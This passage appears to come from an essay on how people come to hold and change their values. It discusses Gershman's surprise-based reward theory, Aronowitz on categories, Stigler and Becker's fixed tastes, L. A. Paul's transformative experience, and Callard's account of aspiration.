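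Gershman cites evidence that people care about improvement as well as how much they get. For example, they tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. People at risk of Huntington's disease often underestimate their risk and avoid being tested, as we would expect of someone avoiding a bad surprise. Other theories could also explain these findings, none of which is direct evidence of how people choose their goals.

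The theory lets people's goals change but fixes the formula they use to choose them. Two people with the same formula will choose different goals because they expect different things, and each will choose new goals as she learns. But neither can learn from surprise that surprise is not worth pursuing. Gershman has good reason to fix the formula, since people who could choose any reward might decide to find everything blissful. His formula removes that temptation, because someone who finds everything worth 100 and expects 100 gets no surprise. This safeguard would fail if she could also rewrite the formula.

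### How people divide up situations

So far, we have taken a person's ends to be whatever she rewards, values or pursues. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that people's values also lie partly in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. Yet when she plans a meal, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something of her old life.

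Aronowitz points out that rebuilding one's categories whenever one's wants changed would take a lot of effort. People's categories also have other sources. In one experiment, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, a point at which French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz knows of no experiment that tests whether people's *past values* survive in their categories.

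If she is right, Masha can resolve the conflict either by dropping the question or by reconsidering what she gave up. Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who picks up his brother's habit of noticing what is good or bad for birds. She thinks the habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds. This seems to give habit too much weight, since Zaid would hardly have a reason to start caring about accents if his brother had taught him to sort people by accent. Aronowitz says that such reasons need not be decisive. She also says we can ask whether a way of dividing things up comes from a good source, but we would need another standard to judge the source.

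### Fixed tastes

Economists can avoid the problem by denying that basic tastes change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) maintains that tastes do not change capriciously or differ much between people. It explains apparent changes by consumption capital, meaning the skill and experience that make a person better at enjoying something. Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner 1 unit of musical enjoyment and an hour of pop songs gives her 2. After a hundred hours of opera, an hour of it gives her 3. She switches to opera, but her basic taste for musical enjoyment has not changed.

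An article in Mises Daily objects that this rules out changes of taste by definition. The objection is fair if an economist infers a person's consumption capital from her choices, because some amount of it will explain any switch. The editor of the journal that published Stigler and Becker's paper similarly told them that their sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield refutable hypotheses. If we can measure experience separately, the theory would predict, for instance, that people who have heard more opera will get more out of the next one.

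Having a child is harder to treat as gaining a skill. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. A woman cannot know what being a mother will be like for her until she is one, and motherhood may also change what she wants. Suppose the nurse now assigns a utility of 6 to staying childless and 4 to having a child, but as a mother would assign them 3 and 9. She maximises her present utility by staying childless and her later utility by having a child, and neither set of utilities determines which she should use. Stigler and Becker could say that both sets reflect one underlying taste, but she still could not work out in advance how much she would enjoy motherhood. Paul suggests that people can instead choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

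### Aspiring to a new value

Many changes are more gradual than becoming a parent, and people work at them. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how anyone could give herself new values. If the new values follow from her old ones, she has not really changed, and if they don't, it is hard to see how the change was her own doing.

Callard's answer is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she only partly grasps. A student who takes a music class because she wants to love music can't yet say what is so good about it. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one she recognises as an imperfect version of the reason she hopes to have later. *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress* distinguishes aspiration from living up to values one already has, as when somebody overcomes weakness of will.

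*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants respect their pursuits but have no desire to engage in them. It says that a music student's proleptic reason combines an ordinary reason she already has with a better one she does not have yet, so neither explains why she wants to learn about music for its own sake. This is a strong objection, since people who sign up for music classes usually like some music already. The student may just be making a vague end more precise, as in Petersen's account. De Font-Reaulx could say that the student has heard enough from people who love music to expect a lot of value in it, but has too little experience to estimate how much.

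Callard's chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* adds that we can aspire only to something we think is worth valuing, because nobody can learn to see value that isn't there. If there is nothing good about being a gangster, a person can have the ambition to become one but cannot aspire to it. Callard holds people responsible for their good values to the extent that they acquired them by aspiring. Sripada would object that a person's reward function determined whether she would aspire.

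The nurse kept her promises as a child because her parents praised her for it. She may later have worked out for herself why it matters that others can rely on her, or the praise may just have left her attached to keeping her word. In Callard's view, she deserves credit for her reliability only if she worked out some of the reasons for herself, even if she would visit her father just as faithfully either way.
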